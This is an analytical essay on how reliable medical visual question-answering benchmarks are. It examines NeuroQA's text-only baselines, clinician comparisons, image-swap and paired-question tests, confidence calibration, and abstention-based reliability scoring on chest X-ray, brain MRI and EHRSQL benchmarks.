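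A score below 1 is also ambiguous, because a model could beat the baseline by using the ages in the questions. The score depends heavily on which text-only accuracy is used as the floor. With a floor of 44.6%, Gemini-3.1-Pro's score falls from 1.04 to 0.95 and the network's from 1.11 to 1.02. Finally, the formula assumes that 100% accuracy is attainable. If wrong or invisible gold answers limited a perfect reader to 70%, the best possible score would be 0.59.

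The network's low score is weak evidence that NeuroQA is hard even for a trained system, because the network lacked information that many of the questions require. Abbasi and colleagues take the score as a sign of that difficulty, but the network received only the scan and a code for the template, not the answer options. It had to choose a position from A to D without knowing which answer was there, so its score of 25.5%, which is chance, is no surprise. The code also left out the numbers in the question, so "Is this a T1-weighted MRI scan?" had the same code as the question about T2, another type of MRI scan. The network scored 43.1% on questions about the type of scan, while Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 99.2%.

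### Why did clinicians do so badly?

A radiology resident and a neurosurgery resident each answered 100 test questions, one from each of 100 templates, using a viewer that showed the scan from three directions. They scored 46.7% and 51.1% on the 90 closed questions, an average of 48.9%. The best model scored 47.5% on the full test set. The residents' average and the model's score are both below the published floor of 49.4%, although the residents and the model could see the scans.

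The puzzle comes partly from an unsuitable comparison. The model is about three points above the fairer floor of 44.6%. The clinicians' sample had a different mix of questions, with 81% yes/no questions instead of 58%, so chance was 45.3% rather than 39.5%. With only 90 questions, the 95% confidence interval for either clinician extends about ten points in each direction. The sample is too small to tell whether clinicians do better than the baseline, or even better than guessing. But it suggests that they would score far below 100%, for which there are several possible reasons.

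People can't answer some of the questions by looking at the scan. Abbasi and colleagues call 131 templates "image-grounded", meaning that a person can answer them from the viewer. They call the other 72 "image-informed", because the answers depend on exact measurements or clinical tests. These 72 templates produced 46% of all the questions. The severity template with the most questions, 1,397, is about a person's expected level of fluid cognition, or ability to solve new problems. A scan provides at best weak evidence of that.

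The clinicians scored 42.1% on image-informed questions and 50.0% on image-grounded ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but with only 38 and 62 questions it could easily be due to chance. A score of 50% is also very low for questions that should be answerable from the scan, so labels that aren't visible in the scan can't fully explain the low scores.

*Confident but Unreliable* (2026) uses more visible labels for its brain MRI questions. Its gold answers about whether there is a tumour, and on which side, come from an expert's outline of the tumour on the exact slice the model receives. However, all the healthy volunteers' scans come from one collection and the tumour patients' scans from another, so a system trained on such data could learn to recognise the collection instead of the tumour.

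Cut-offs are another likely reason for the low scores. Asking whether a structure is larger than the population median balances the yes and no answers, but many people are close to the median. If volumes follow a normal distribution and a reader's estimates have random errors as large as the natural variation between people, the reader will be on the correct side of the median only 75% of the time, or 65% if the errors are twice as large. NeuroQA excludes questions about which side of the brain has the larger structure when the difference is below 10%, because people can't see such small differences, but it keeps the median questions.

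Their reviewers also objected that volumes are impossible to judge by eye. Abbasi and colleagues deliberately kept many of these questions because a model might be able to measure what a doctor cannot see. That is reasonable, since FreeSurfer can get such measurements from a scan, but it means the clinicians' score is not an upper limit for models. The "image-grounded" label is also too broad, since it covers all the templates about volume measurements.

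Some gold answers may be wrong. The two clinicians gave the same answer to 56 questions, and 29 of these shared answers disagreed with the gold answer. The researchers take this as a sign that the image-informed questions ask for things people can't see. But only 18 of the 56 questions were image-informed, so at least 11 of the 29 disagreements were on image-grounded questions. The clinicians agreed with each other but not with the gold answer on at least seven of the 15 questions about whether a finding was present. The clinicians may have used the ordinary clinical meaning of "enlarged" while the gold answer used a numerical cut-off, or the gold answer may have been mistaken.

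Some gold answers had certainly been wrong earlier. In one collection of tumour scans, the side of the brain named in the report matched the side on the scan for only 49% of 220 patients. The program had also misread "no midline shift" in a report as a midline shift, a displacement of the brain to one side. The researchers corrected or removed these answers, but they had found the problems by having experts review only 24 questions and then another 57, so they probably missed other errors. Having senior neuroradiologists re-examine the 29 disputed questions would help separate wrong gold answers from findings that are hard to see.

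Cut-offs and invisible labels probably explain much of the clinicians' low score, but 100 questions are too few to determine how much each contributes. The questions seem to work when the answer is plainly visible. Both clinicians correctly answered their two questions about the type of scan, and Gemini-3.1-Pro correctly answered nearly all of its questions in that category. Without them, its closed score would be about 45%.

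Removing shortcuts does not by itself make a benchmark valid. If the builder replaced every gold answer with a coin toss, no text-only system could beat chance, but neither could even an expert radiologist with the image. A low text-only score is useful only alongside evidence that a person or program can do well with the image. For NeuroQA, a panel of experts could provide this evidence for the visible findings, and a program that measures volumes independently of FreeSurfer could provide it for the measurements.

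### The network's lead on open questions

On the open questions, the small network's answers matched the gold answer exactly 59.6% of the time, against 22.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The published table lists a text-only score of 0%, but the researchers assigned that score instead of measuring it, on the grounds that a fixed answer cannot reliably match free text. The zero therefore doesn't show that the network's whole score comes from the scans.

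For many of these questions, it can. About half of the open questions have only two likely answers: male or female, left or right, enlarged or normal. Always giving the more common one would score roughly 25% on the open questions overall, which is more than Gemini-3.1-Pro scored with the scans. Tests without the scans also show that zero is far too low:

| Exact matches on open questions | Without the scan | With the scan | Difference |
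|---|---|---|---|
| Trained image network | 41.9% | 59.6% | +17.7 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 6.5% | 23.2% | +16.7 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 25.3% | 24.4% | −0.9 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25.5% | 18.0% | −7.5 points |

(Gemini's 23.2% differs slightly from the 22.9% above because these tests leave out comparisons between two scans.)

The scans add about as much to the network's score as to Gemini's, so the network's lead is nearly as large without them. The network chooses from 379 answers that occurred in training and has learned which are common, while Gemini has to produce an answer without being given the expected wording. Abbasi and colleagues also attribute the network's high score to its fit to the training answers.

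Exact matching makes this disadvantage worse. Two people checked 291 open answers from three other models. They accepted 27.5% of the answers, but only 14.2% matched the gold answer exactly. On questions that required reasoning about the findings, they accepted 27.6%, but none of those answers matched exactly.

The comparison therefore shows that training on a benchmark's answers helps, not that a tiny network interprets brain scans better than Gemini. The network scored 17.7 points higher with the scans than without them, which is some evidence that it learned to use them, but the size of this gain is also uncertain. The network had trained with scans, so removing them gave it an unfamiliar input. A network trained without scans from the start might score higher than the 41.9% this one scored without them.

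### Shortcut margins on other benchmarks

Abbasi and colleagues compared NeuroQA with six other sets of closed medical questions on a measure they call the shortcut margin. For each set, they took the higher of the majority-per-template baseline's score and Gemini-2.5-Pro's score without the images, then subtracted the score expected by chance.

Only some of these benchmarks use templates. Gai and colleagues filled in the closed questions in 3D-RAD from labels for chest CT scans. *M3D* (Bai, Du and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write multiple-choice questions from reports on five fixed topics, such as the organ shown or the location of an abnormality. The questions in *MedXpertQA* (2025) come from specialist medical exams. Bae and colleagues list PathVQA as synthetic and the source of its images as a pathology textbook.

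The last column of the table shows the margin as a share of the distance between chance and 100%.

| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Chance | Without images | Margin | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroQA | Templates | 39.5% | 44.6% | +5.1 points | 8% |
| PathVQA, yes/no | Generated, textbook source | 50.0% | 63.3% | +13.3 points | 27% |
| 3D-RAD | Templates | 45.1% | 68.6% | +23.5 points | 43% |
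| MedBookVQA | Medical textbook | 25.0% | 49.2% | +24.2 points | 32% |
| MedXpertQA, with images | Medical exams | 20.0% | 46.7% | +26.7 points | 33% |
| M3D-VQA | Language model, five fixed topics | 25.0% | 52.0% | +27.0 points | 36% |
| MMMU, health and medicine | College-level questions | 26.0% | 55.1% | +29.1 points | 39% |

NeuroQA has by far the smallest margin, so balancing removed the simplest shortcuts. The two benchmarks that clearly fill templates from records, NeuroQA and 3D-RAD, are at opposite ends of the last column. As with ECG-QA, the balance of the answers seems to matter more than the use of templates.

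The ranking of the other benchmarks is less informative. 3D-RAD's margin is the third smallest in points but the largest as a share of the possible gain, because guessing already gets 45% of its questions right. The margins also combine gains from shortcuts with gains from legitimate clues, such as the symptoms described in exam questions.

The comparison also favours NeuroQA because the researchers balanced it, but not the other benchmarks, against one of the two scores that define the margin. On NeuroQA's public test set, the published floor of 49.4% would nearly double the margin, to 9.9 points. A fairer comparison would train the same text-only model on each benchmark's questions.

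The figure for 3D-RAD helps show whether the fully trained model, which scored 82.4% on detecting findings, had learned to do more than answer "no". The learning curve had left this open. About 80% of the closed questions are detection questions, and the rest have four options. If a majority baseline scores no more than 68.6% overall, it can score at most about 79% on the detection questions, assuming it does no worse than chance on the others. The trained model therefore did at least slightly better than a constant "no", but the scans may have added as little as three points.

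## From accuracy to reliability: swapped images, paired questions and abstention

Removing shortcuts makes an accuracy figure easier to interpret, but it is still only the share of one fixed set of questions that a system got right. People often take a high score as evidence that a system is reliable, and that word can stand for quite different claims:

- The system would score about the same on new questions.
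- Its answers stay right when someone rewords the question or changes the evidence.
- Users can tell which answers are likely to be wrong, or the system withholds them.

Accuracy alone does not show how reliable a system is. Suppose two systems each answer 80% of X-ray questions correctly. One makes its mistakes on small, faint findings and reports low confidence there, while the other is equally confident about everything. A doctor can check only the low-confidence answers from the first system but has to check every answer from the second.

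*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, all independent of raw capability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) applies the same dimensions to AI systems in general. Consistency here means that repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome, which is a weaker requirement than getting the same score on new questions. A system with no randomness is perfectly consistent, but its score can depend heavily on which questions the benchmark's builder happened to generate.

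### How many independent questions a benchmark contains

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger pool. If the builder drew each question independently, adding questions would steadily reduce the error in the score. But questions from one template are not independent, because a system that misunderstands the template will probably fail on most of them. After 26 wrong answers to "Is the right hippocampal volume above the population median?", a 27th adds little information.

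Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, credits to the statistician Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

Here *m* is the average number of questions per template, and *r* is the correlation between a system's results on two questions from the same template. *r* is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if the system gets either all or none of each template's questions right. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number, which is how many independent questions would give an equally precise score.

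NeuroQA's public test set has 5,524 questions. If all 203 of the benchmark's templates occur in it, they average about 27 questions each. With an illustrative *r* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 26 × 0.2 = 6.2, so the test set gives the same precision as about 890 independent questions. For a system that scores around 50%, the standard error rises from 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points.

A correlation of 0.2 is not extreme. For a system that scores 50% overall, it means accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of about 22 points. Miller's figures for three other benchmarks allow a rough comparison. In DROP and RACE-H, groups of questions share a passage, and MGSM contains the same mathematics questions in several languages. Miller calculated each benchmark's standard error with and without a correction for these groups, and the ratio of the two implies a value for *r*.

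| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Corrected error ÷ uncorrected | Implied *r* | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 0.54 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 0.28 | about 710 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 0.09 | about 2,890 |

The last two columns are approximate because they assume groups of equal size. They also describe passages and translations, so the value for medical templates could be quite different. Anyone with a system's individual answers could calculate that value.

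Generating more questions from the same templates soon stops helping, and writing new templates would help much more. With *r* at 0.2, even an unlimited number of questions from 203 templates would be equivalent to at most 203 / 0.2 = 1,015 independent questions.

Whether to group questions by template when estimating uncertainty depends on the claim. If a hospital will only ever ask questions from these 203 templates, the templates are not a sample from a larger set, and the uncertainty comes from the patients. The questions should then be grouped by patient, since several can concern one scan. If the claim is about new kinds of question, they should be grouped by template. Abbasi and colleagues' 95% interval for NeuroQA's majority baseline, 44.1% to 45.1%, uses neither grouping and treats all 45,545 closed questions as independent.

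Even after a correction like Miller's, confidence intervals tend to be too narrow when a benchmark has few templates. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for such corrections, and MIMIC-CXR-VQA has only 48 templates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several methods on simulated questions in groups. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the groups produced intervals that contained the true score as often as they should at every sample size.

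Comparing two systems is easier, because both usually do badly on the same questions and some of the noise cancels out. Miller therefore recommends calculating the difference question by question. If each score has a standard error of 1.7 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the difference also has a standard error of 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 if the errors were uncorrelated. Gemini-3.1-Pro's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-5.2 on NeuroQA would still be smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

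### Swapping the X-ray

A precise score can still come from a system that would give the same answers about any image. The chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues tests this by keeping the question and changing the X-ray. It uses 2,548 yes-or-no questions:

- 1,400 ask about a finding or, for normal X-rays, any acute abnormality. The answer is "yes" to 650 and "no" to 750.
- 452 ask about a finding that a radiologist has outlined on the X-ray, so the answer is always "yes".
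- 696 ask whether a sentence from a report describes the X-ray accurately.

The researchers tested eight openly available systems: five multimodal models, two text-only models, and RAD-DINO, an image network with a simple classifier for each finding. RAD-DINO never receives the question.

Suppose a system correctly answers "yes" to "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" In a same-label swap, the researchers replace the X-ray with one from another patient who also has pneumonia, so the answer should stay the same. In an opposite-label swap, the new patient has no pneumonia, so the answer should change. They made both swaps for the 1,852 questions about findings and calculated three rates from the answers that were originally right:

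- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stayed the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate is the share that changed after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium is the flip rate minus the share that changed after a same-label swap.

Gemma-4-26B has a flip rate of 53.6%, and 22.3% of its answers changed after a same-label swap, so the premium is about 31 points. Subtracting the same-label rate matters because a system that changes its answers at random would also have a high flip rate.

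| System | Accuracy, all questions | Same after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Premium | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (image only) | 72.2%* | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses the image |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses the image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses the image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses the image |
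| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| MedGemma-27B-text (text only) | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B (text only) | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores the image |

(*RAD-DINO answers only the questions about findings.)

A system counts as using the image if its premium is clearly above zero, and as ignoring it if none of its correct answers change. Mistral fits neither group, since its answers change about as often when they should stay the same as when they should change. Accuracy alone would not distinguish Mistral from LLaVA-Med, which answers "yes" to every question, because their scores are 1.3 points apart. Always answering "no" would score higher than both. The researchers fixed the rule before running the opposite-label swap, and all eight systems fell into the same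 groups on 1,380 questions from another hospital.

Even the systems that use the image changed only about half of their correct answers when the label was reversed. In the other half, they may have ignored the new X-ray or misread it. The average of Gemma's two rates, about 66%, is its accuracy on the replacement X-rays, which is similar to the four systems' balanced accuracy of 62% to 69% on the original questions. If Gemma only misread a third of all X-rays, regardless of the answer, both of its rates would be about 66%. But it keeps its answers much more often than it changes them, so it probably also leans towards a particular answer for each finding.

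This effect varies by finding. The four systems changed between 67% and 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. On atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only between 2% and 6%.

A positive premium also doesn't prove that a system recognised the finding. The researchers chose the replacement X-rays only by whether they had the same or the opposite label for that finding, so the images could also differ in other findings, medical devices and the direction of the view. A system that detects chest drains instead of pneumothorax would often change its answer correctly. When the researchers kept only the cases where all three X-rays had the same view, the four systems' premiums remained clearly positive, at 16 to 34 points, so the view alone doesn't explain them.

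To test whether the systems used the right part of the image, the researchers blacked out the area that a radiologist had outlined. The three multimodal models that use the image then changed 18% to 34% of their correct answers, compared with 3% to 10% when the researchers blacked out an area of the same size in a corner. These models therefore depend on the outlined area to some extent, but this test can't measure exactly how much, because a finding such as fluid in both lungs is also visible outside the outline.

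### From 91.8% to 46.4% without an X-ray

MedGemma-27B-text scored 91.8% on the 452 questions about outlined findings without being given any X-rays. On those of the questions that both models answered, it scored 4.5 points higher than Gemma, the best multimodal model overall. It scored 46.4% on the 1,400 questions with mixed answers.

MedGemma-27B-text answered "yes" to 93% of the questions about findings. Always answering "yes" would score 100% on the first set, where every finding is present, and 46.4% on the second, mixed set. The model's balanced accuracy on the mixed set was 49.5%, no better than chance. Its tendency to answer "yes" was enough to score well on the first set, even though, unlike the text-only model that ranked first on ReXVQA, it had not trained on the benchmark's questions.

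Default answers also complicate the common test of removing the image. When the researchers replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that use the image answered "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy on those questions was the share whose correct answer was "no". The test shows what a model does without visual evidence, but not how much it relies on a real X-ray. Abbasi and colleagues include image removal in a protocol for NeuroQA, but also require that a model rarely describes an image it hasn't received and rarely contradicts the measurements of one it has.

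Small changes to the wording also had a large effect, mostly on the form of the response. The standard question included an instruction to answer with a single word. When the researchers shortened it to "Is pneumonia present? Yes or No.", Qwen still gave a usable answer in all 452 cases about outlined findings, Gemma in 54% and Mistral in 0.2%. Mistral usually began an explanation and reached the length limit before answering. A user could fix this by raising the limit, so it is much less serious than giving the same answer about every X-ray.

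### Comparison with radiologists

Two radiologists, with eight and ten years of experience, answered 200 of the audit's questions, half of them about findings that were present. They scored 86% and 82%, while the eight systems scored between 50% and 73%. Each system was less accurate than either radiologist by more than chance could explain. The radiologists may have been helped by seeing larger versions of the X-rays, 512 pixels across instead of 224. But the labels came from reports, and the radiologists agreed with each other on only 81% of the cases, so some of their apparent errors are probably due to ambiguous X-rays or wrong labels.

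The result was very different on 80 other cases, all of which had the finding. Three radiologists scored 81%, 74% and 59%. MedGemma-27B-text scored 84% without the X-rays, and LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering "yes". The researchers had chosen these cases partly because several multimodal models got them wrong, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on ordinary X-rays. But they show that a comparison with experts can easily mislead if the test has no negative cases.

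The audit tested only openly available models, using small images and simple prompts. Today's leading commercial models might do much better. Anyone with access to a commercial model could run the same swaps, since they require only the model's answers.

### Two questions about one image

A tester can also keep the image and change the question. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in ProbMed, a set of 57,132 yes-or-no questions about 6,303 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. A program generated most of the questions in pairs from records of each image. If a brain scan shows a lesion in the right temporal lobe, one question asks whether the lesion is there, and the other asks whether it is in the right thalamus. A model gets credit only if it answers "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

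A system that always answers "yes" is right on every question whose answer is yes and wrong on every question whose answer is no. It therefore scores 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs, while random guessing scores 50% and 25%.

GPT-4o scored 76.3% on ProbMed's single questions and 55.6% with paired scoring. The average drop across the 12 models tested was 28 points. A drop like this is unsurprising, because even a model whose mistakes are independent gets fewer pairs than single questions right. If it answered 76.3% of single questions correctly, it would get 58% of pairs right (0.763²).

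In a smaller test, medical experts took 118 "yes" questions from VQA-RAD and wrote a matching question for each whose correct answer is "no". The two percentages published for each model are enough to work out how many pairs it got fully right, half right and fully wrong.

| System | Single questions right | Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 65 pairs (55.1%) | 35 | 18 |
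| LLaVA-v1 | 62.3% | 30 pairs (25.4%) | 87 | 1 |
| GPT-4V | 58.5% | 40 pairs (33.9%) | 58 | 20 |
| LLaVA-Med-v1 | 43.2% | 4 pairs (3.4%) | 94 | 20 |
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0 pairs | 118 | 0 |
| Random guessing, on average | 50% | 29.5 pairs (25%) | 59 | 29.5 |

The correct answers in a pair are opposites, so a model that gets exactly one right has usually given the same answer to both. LLaVA-v1 did this in about three quarters of the pairs. It scores higher than GPT-4V on single questions but lower on pairs. Its paired score is far below the 39% expected if its mistakes were independent, while GPT-4o's is above the 49% expected for it on the same assumption.

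This also explains how models can do "worse than random", in the words of the paper's title. On ProbMed's questions about specific findings, GPT-4o scored 29.3% with paired scoring, against 35.7% for random guessing. (Guessing gets more than 25% because some of the questions apparently have no partner.) The lower score doesn't mean GPT-4o knew less than a random guesser. Random guessing produces different answers to the two questions half the time and so gets some pairs right by luck, whereas a model that repeats the same answer gets the pair wrong. GPT-4o and the other models in the study are also well behind today's best.

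Mistakes in the answer key affect scores on pairs more than scores on single questions. Two experts checked 1,090 of ProbMed's questions and accepted 97.8% of the answers. If the errors are independent, a perfect reader would score about 95.6% on pairs. The program also chose the false findings at random, so some could be present in the image but missing from its caption.

A model that always gives the same answer gets no credit on paired questions, but pairing doesn't rule out every text-only shortcut. The two questions are worded differently, so a model could learn, for example, that the rarer-sounding finding is usually the false one. A text-only model trained on enough such pairs might do well. It would still fail Lotfinia and colleagues' opposite-label swap, because the question stays the same while the correct answer changes.

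### Does confidence reveal errors?

Even a system that often misreads X-rays could be useful if doctors could use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Lotfinia and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, and found it was no higher when a correct answer depended on the outlined area of the X-ray. For example, Qwen's confidence averaged 82% for correct answers that changed when the area was blacked out and 94% for those that didn't.

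This is weaker evidence of a problem than it may seem. A model should be confident about a finding that is obvious and extends beyond the outline, and should keep its answer when part of that finding disappears. A borderline answer is more likely to change. The researchers also compared the averages without a statistical test.

Their calibration results are more worrying. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was between 25 and 51 percentage points for the language models. Average confidence in wrong answers ranged from 81% to 98% across systems.

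The confidence figures still contain some information. For the four systems that use the image, the probability of "yes" was higher for an X-ray with a given finding than for one without it in 66% to 76% of comparisons. Rescaling the probabilities could therefore bring them closer to how often "yes" is correct, but it would not help the systems tell the two X-rays apart.

### Confidence on new templates

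A warning is most useful when a question is unlike anything in the training set. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (Somov and Tutubalina, 2025) tested whether text-to-SQL systems can recognise their own mistakes on new query templates. It used a template split of PAUQ, a corrected set of questions about many general databases, and the original split of EHRSQL's hospital questions, in which test questions share their templates with the training set.

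Each fine-tuned model's uncertainty was measured at the least certain part of its query. A second program then decided whether to show or withhold the answer. The table gives results for the best of three such programs, averaged over several training runs. The last column is calculated from the others.

| System and test | Right before withholding | Right and still shown | Errors withheld | Accuracy of answers shown |
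|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, new templates | 73.8% | 40.4% | 60.8% | 80% |
| T5-3B, EHRSQL | 71.2% | 62.6% | 91.9% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B, new templates | 69.7% | 17.3% | 90.7% | 86% |
| Llama 3 8B, EHRSQL | 64.0% | 50.9% | 68.8% | 82% |
| GPT-4 with examples, new templates | 86.0% | 1.4% | 86.8% | 43% |
| GPT-4 with examples, EHRSQL | 54.2% | 43.7% | 79.3% | 82% |

On new templates, T5-3B withheld about half of its answers, but the accuracy of those it gave rose only from 74% to 80%. The answers Llama gave were more accurate, but it withheld four-fifths of its answers. On EHRSQL, all three systems kept most of their correct answers. After recalibration, the models' confidence matched their accuracy well on EHRSQL but not on the new templates.

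Unfamiliar templates are only one difference between the two tests. EHRSQL also includes questions that its database can't answer, and the systems detected these more easily than their own faulty queries. A fairer comparison would use a question split and a template split of the same dataset.

The results also depend heavily on the rule for withholding answers. When a simple cut-off replaced the other program, the GPT-4 system correctly answered 46.2% of the new-template questions rather than 1.4%, and about 92% of the answers it showed were right. Its confidence was therefore informative, but the other program had made poor use of it. With T5-3B, the same cut-off withheld every answer. The researchers had also fitted the rules on part of the new-template test data. A hospital would seldom have such examples, since it can't know in advance which new questions its staff will ask.

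### Scoring what a system withholds

Ordinary accuracy gives a system no reason to withhold an answer, because a guess might be right. The EHRSQL 2024 competition was different. Lee and colleagues define reliability as preferring no answer to a wrong one, and their reliability score gives each question one of these values:

| | System answers correctly | System answers wrongly | System withholds |
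|---|---|---|---|
| The database can answer the question | +1 | −*c* | 0 |
| The database can't answer the question | Not possible | −*c* | +1 |

The final score is the average over all questions, as a percentage. The penalty *c* reflects how harmful a wrong answer would be, and the main ranking used *c* = 10.

Suppose two systems receive the same 100 answerable questions, and each wrong answer carries a 10-point penalty. The first gets 95 right and 5 wrong, so its reliability score is 95 − 5 × 10 = 45. The second gets 85 right and abstains on the other 15, so its reliability score is 85. The first system is 10 points higher on accuracy but 40 points lower on reliability.

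The penalty also determines how sure a system should be before it answers. If its answer is right with probability *p*, answering earns *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A system can apply this rule only if its confidence is reasonably well calibrated, because a model that is 95% confident in most of its wrong answers would still give them.

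Each wrong answer lowers a team's score by the penalty, so comparing the scores with penalties of 0 and 10 gives the number of wrong answers. These include answers to questions that the database can't answer.

| Team | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 10 | Wrong answers out of 1,167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG AI Research & KAIST | 88.2 | 81.3 | 8 |
| PromptMind | 82.6 | 74.9 | 9 |
| ProbGate | 81.9 | 74.2 | 9 |
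| KU-DMIS | 72.1 | 59.2 | 15 |
| AIRI NLP | 68.9 | 44.0 | 29 |
| LTRC-IIITH | 66.8 | 43.7 | 27 |
| Saama Technologies | 53.2 | 36.1 | 20 |
| Project PRIMUS | 14.1 | −713.4 | 849 |
| Withhold every answer | 20.0 | 20.0 | 0 |

The winning system failed on 138 questions, but on 130 of these it withheld an answer it could have given. Only about 1% of the answers it showed were wrong. This system would be much better for a hospital than one that gave 138 wrong answers, but both would have the same accuracy.

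The penalty of 10 did not change the order of the eight teams. Lee and colleagues also calculated scores with a penalty equal to the number of questions, so that one mistake outweighs everything else. Every team then had a negative score, while a system that never answered would have scored 20, so a penalty that large is of little use for choosing a system.

The winning system's low error rate may not carry over to a hospital. The developers trained the system further on the test questions, using its own guesses about which were unanswerable. Lee and colleagues point out that this may not be possible in live use, where questions arrive one at a time. ProbGate chose its confidence threshold using the share of unanswerable questions in the validation set, about 20%, the same as in the test set. A hospital wouldn't know this share in advance, and it could change as staff learned what to ask.

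Eight mistakes are also too few for a precise estimate. If they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of wrong answers would run from about 0.3% to 1.4% of all questions, or a penalty of 3 to 14 points. If several came from the same template, the uncertainty would be greater. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes a similar problem in safety testing. If a model fails 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 roughly independent trials to have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

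### Why templates suit these tests

The repetition in template benchmarks makes it easy to test a system under controlled changes, though it is also the source of much of the evidence against them. A generator can change "left lung" to "right lung" in a question and look up the new answer. It can also keep the question and search the records for an X-ray with the opposite label. If the system's answer doesn't change when it should, there are few possible explanations. Rewording a freely written question, by contrast, often changes both its difficulty and its meaning.

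Yan and colleagues' two tests illustrate the difference in effort. VQA-RAD has no detailed records, so medical experts had to write the false questions by hand, and the test has 118 pairs. For ProbMed, a program generated more than 57,000 questions from the records. Lotfinia and colleagues estimate that their swaps and blackouts need only a few thousand additional answers per system, and the swaps require no outlines of the findings.

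Databases are even more convenient because they involve no images that could be mislabeled. A tester can replace danazol with another drug in "What is the method for ingestion of danazol?" and rerun the gold query for that drug to get the new answer. A wrong gold query or a mislabeled replacement image can still make a correct answer look like a failure.

These tests cover only the changes the builder thought of, in questions the builder wrote. A system can pass every swap on "Is {finding} present?" and still fail when a doctor asks whether a patient's pneumonia has improved since Tuesday. But image swaps don't need generated questions. Doctors could write the questions, and the replacement images could come from a collection of X-rays whose labels cover what the doctors ask about.
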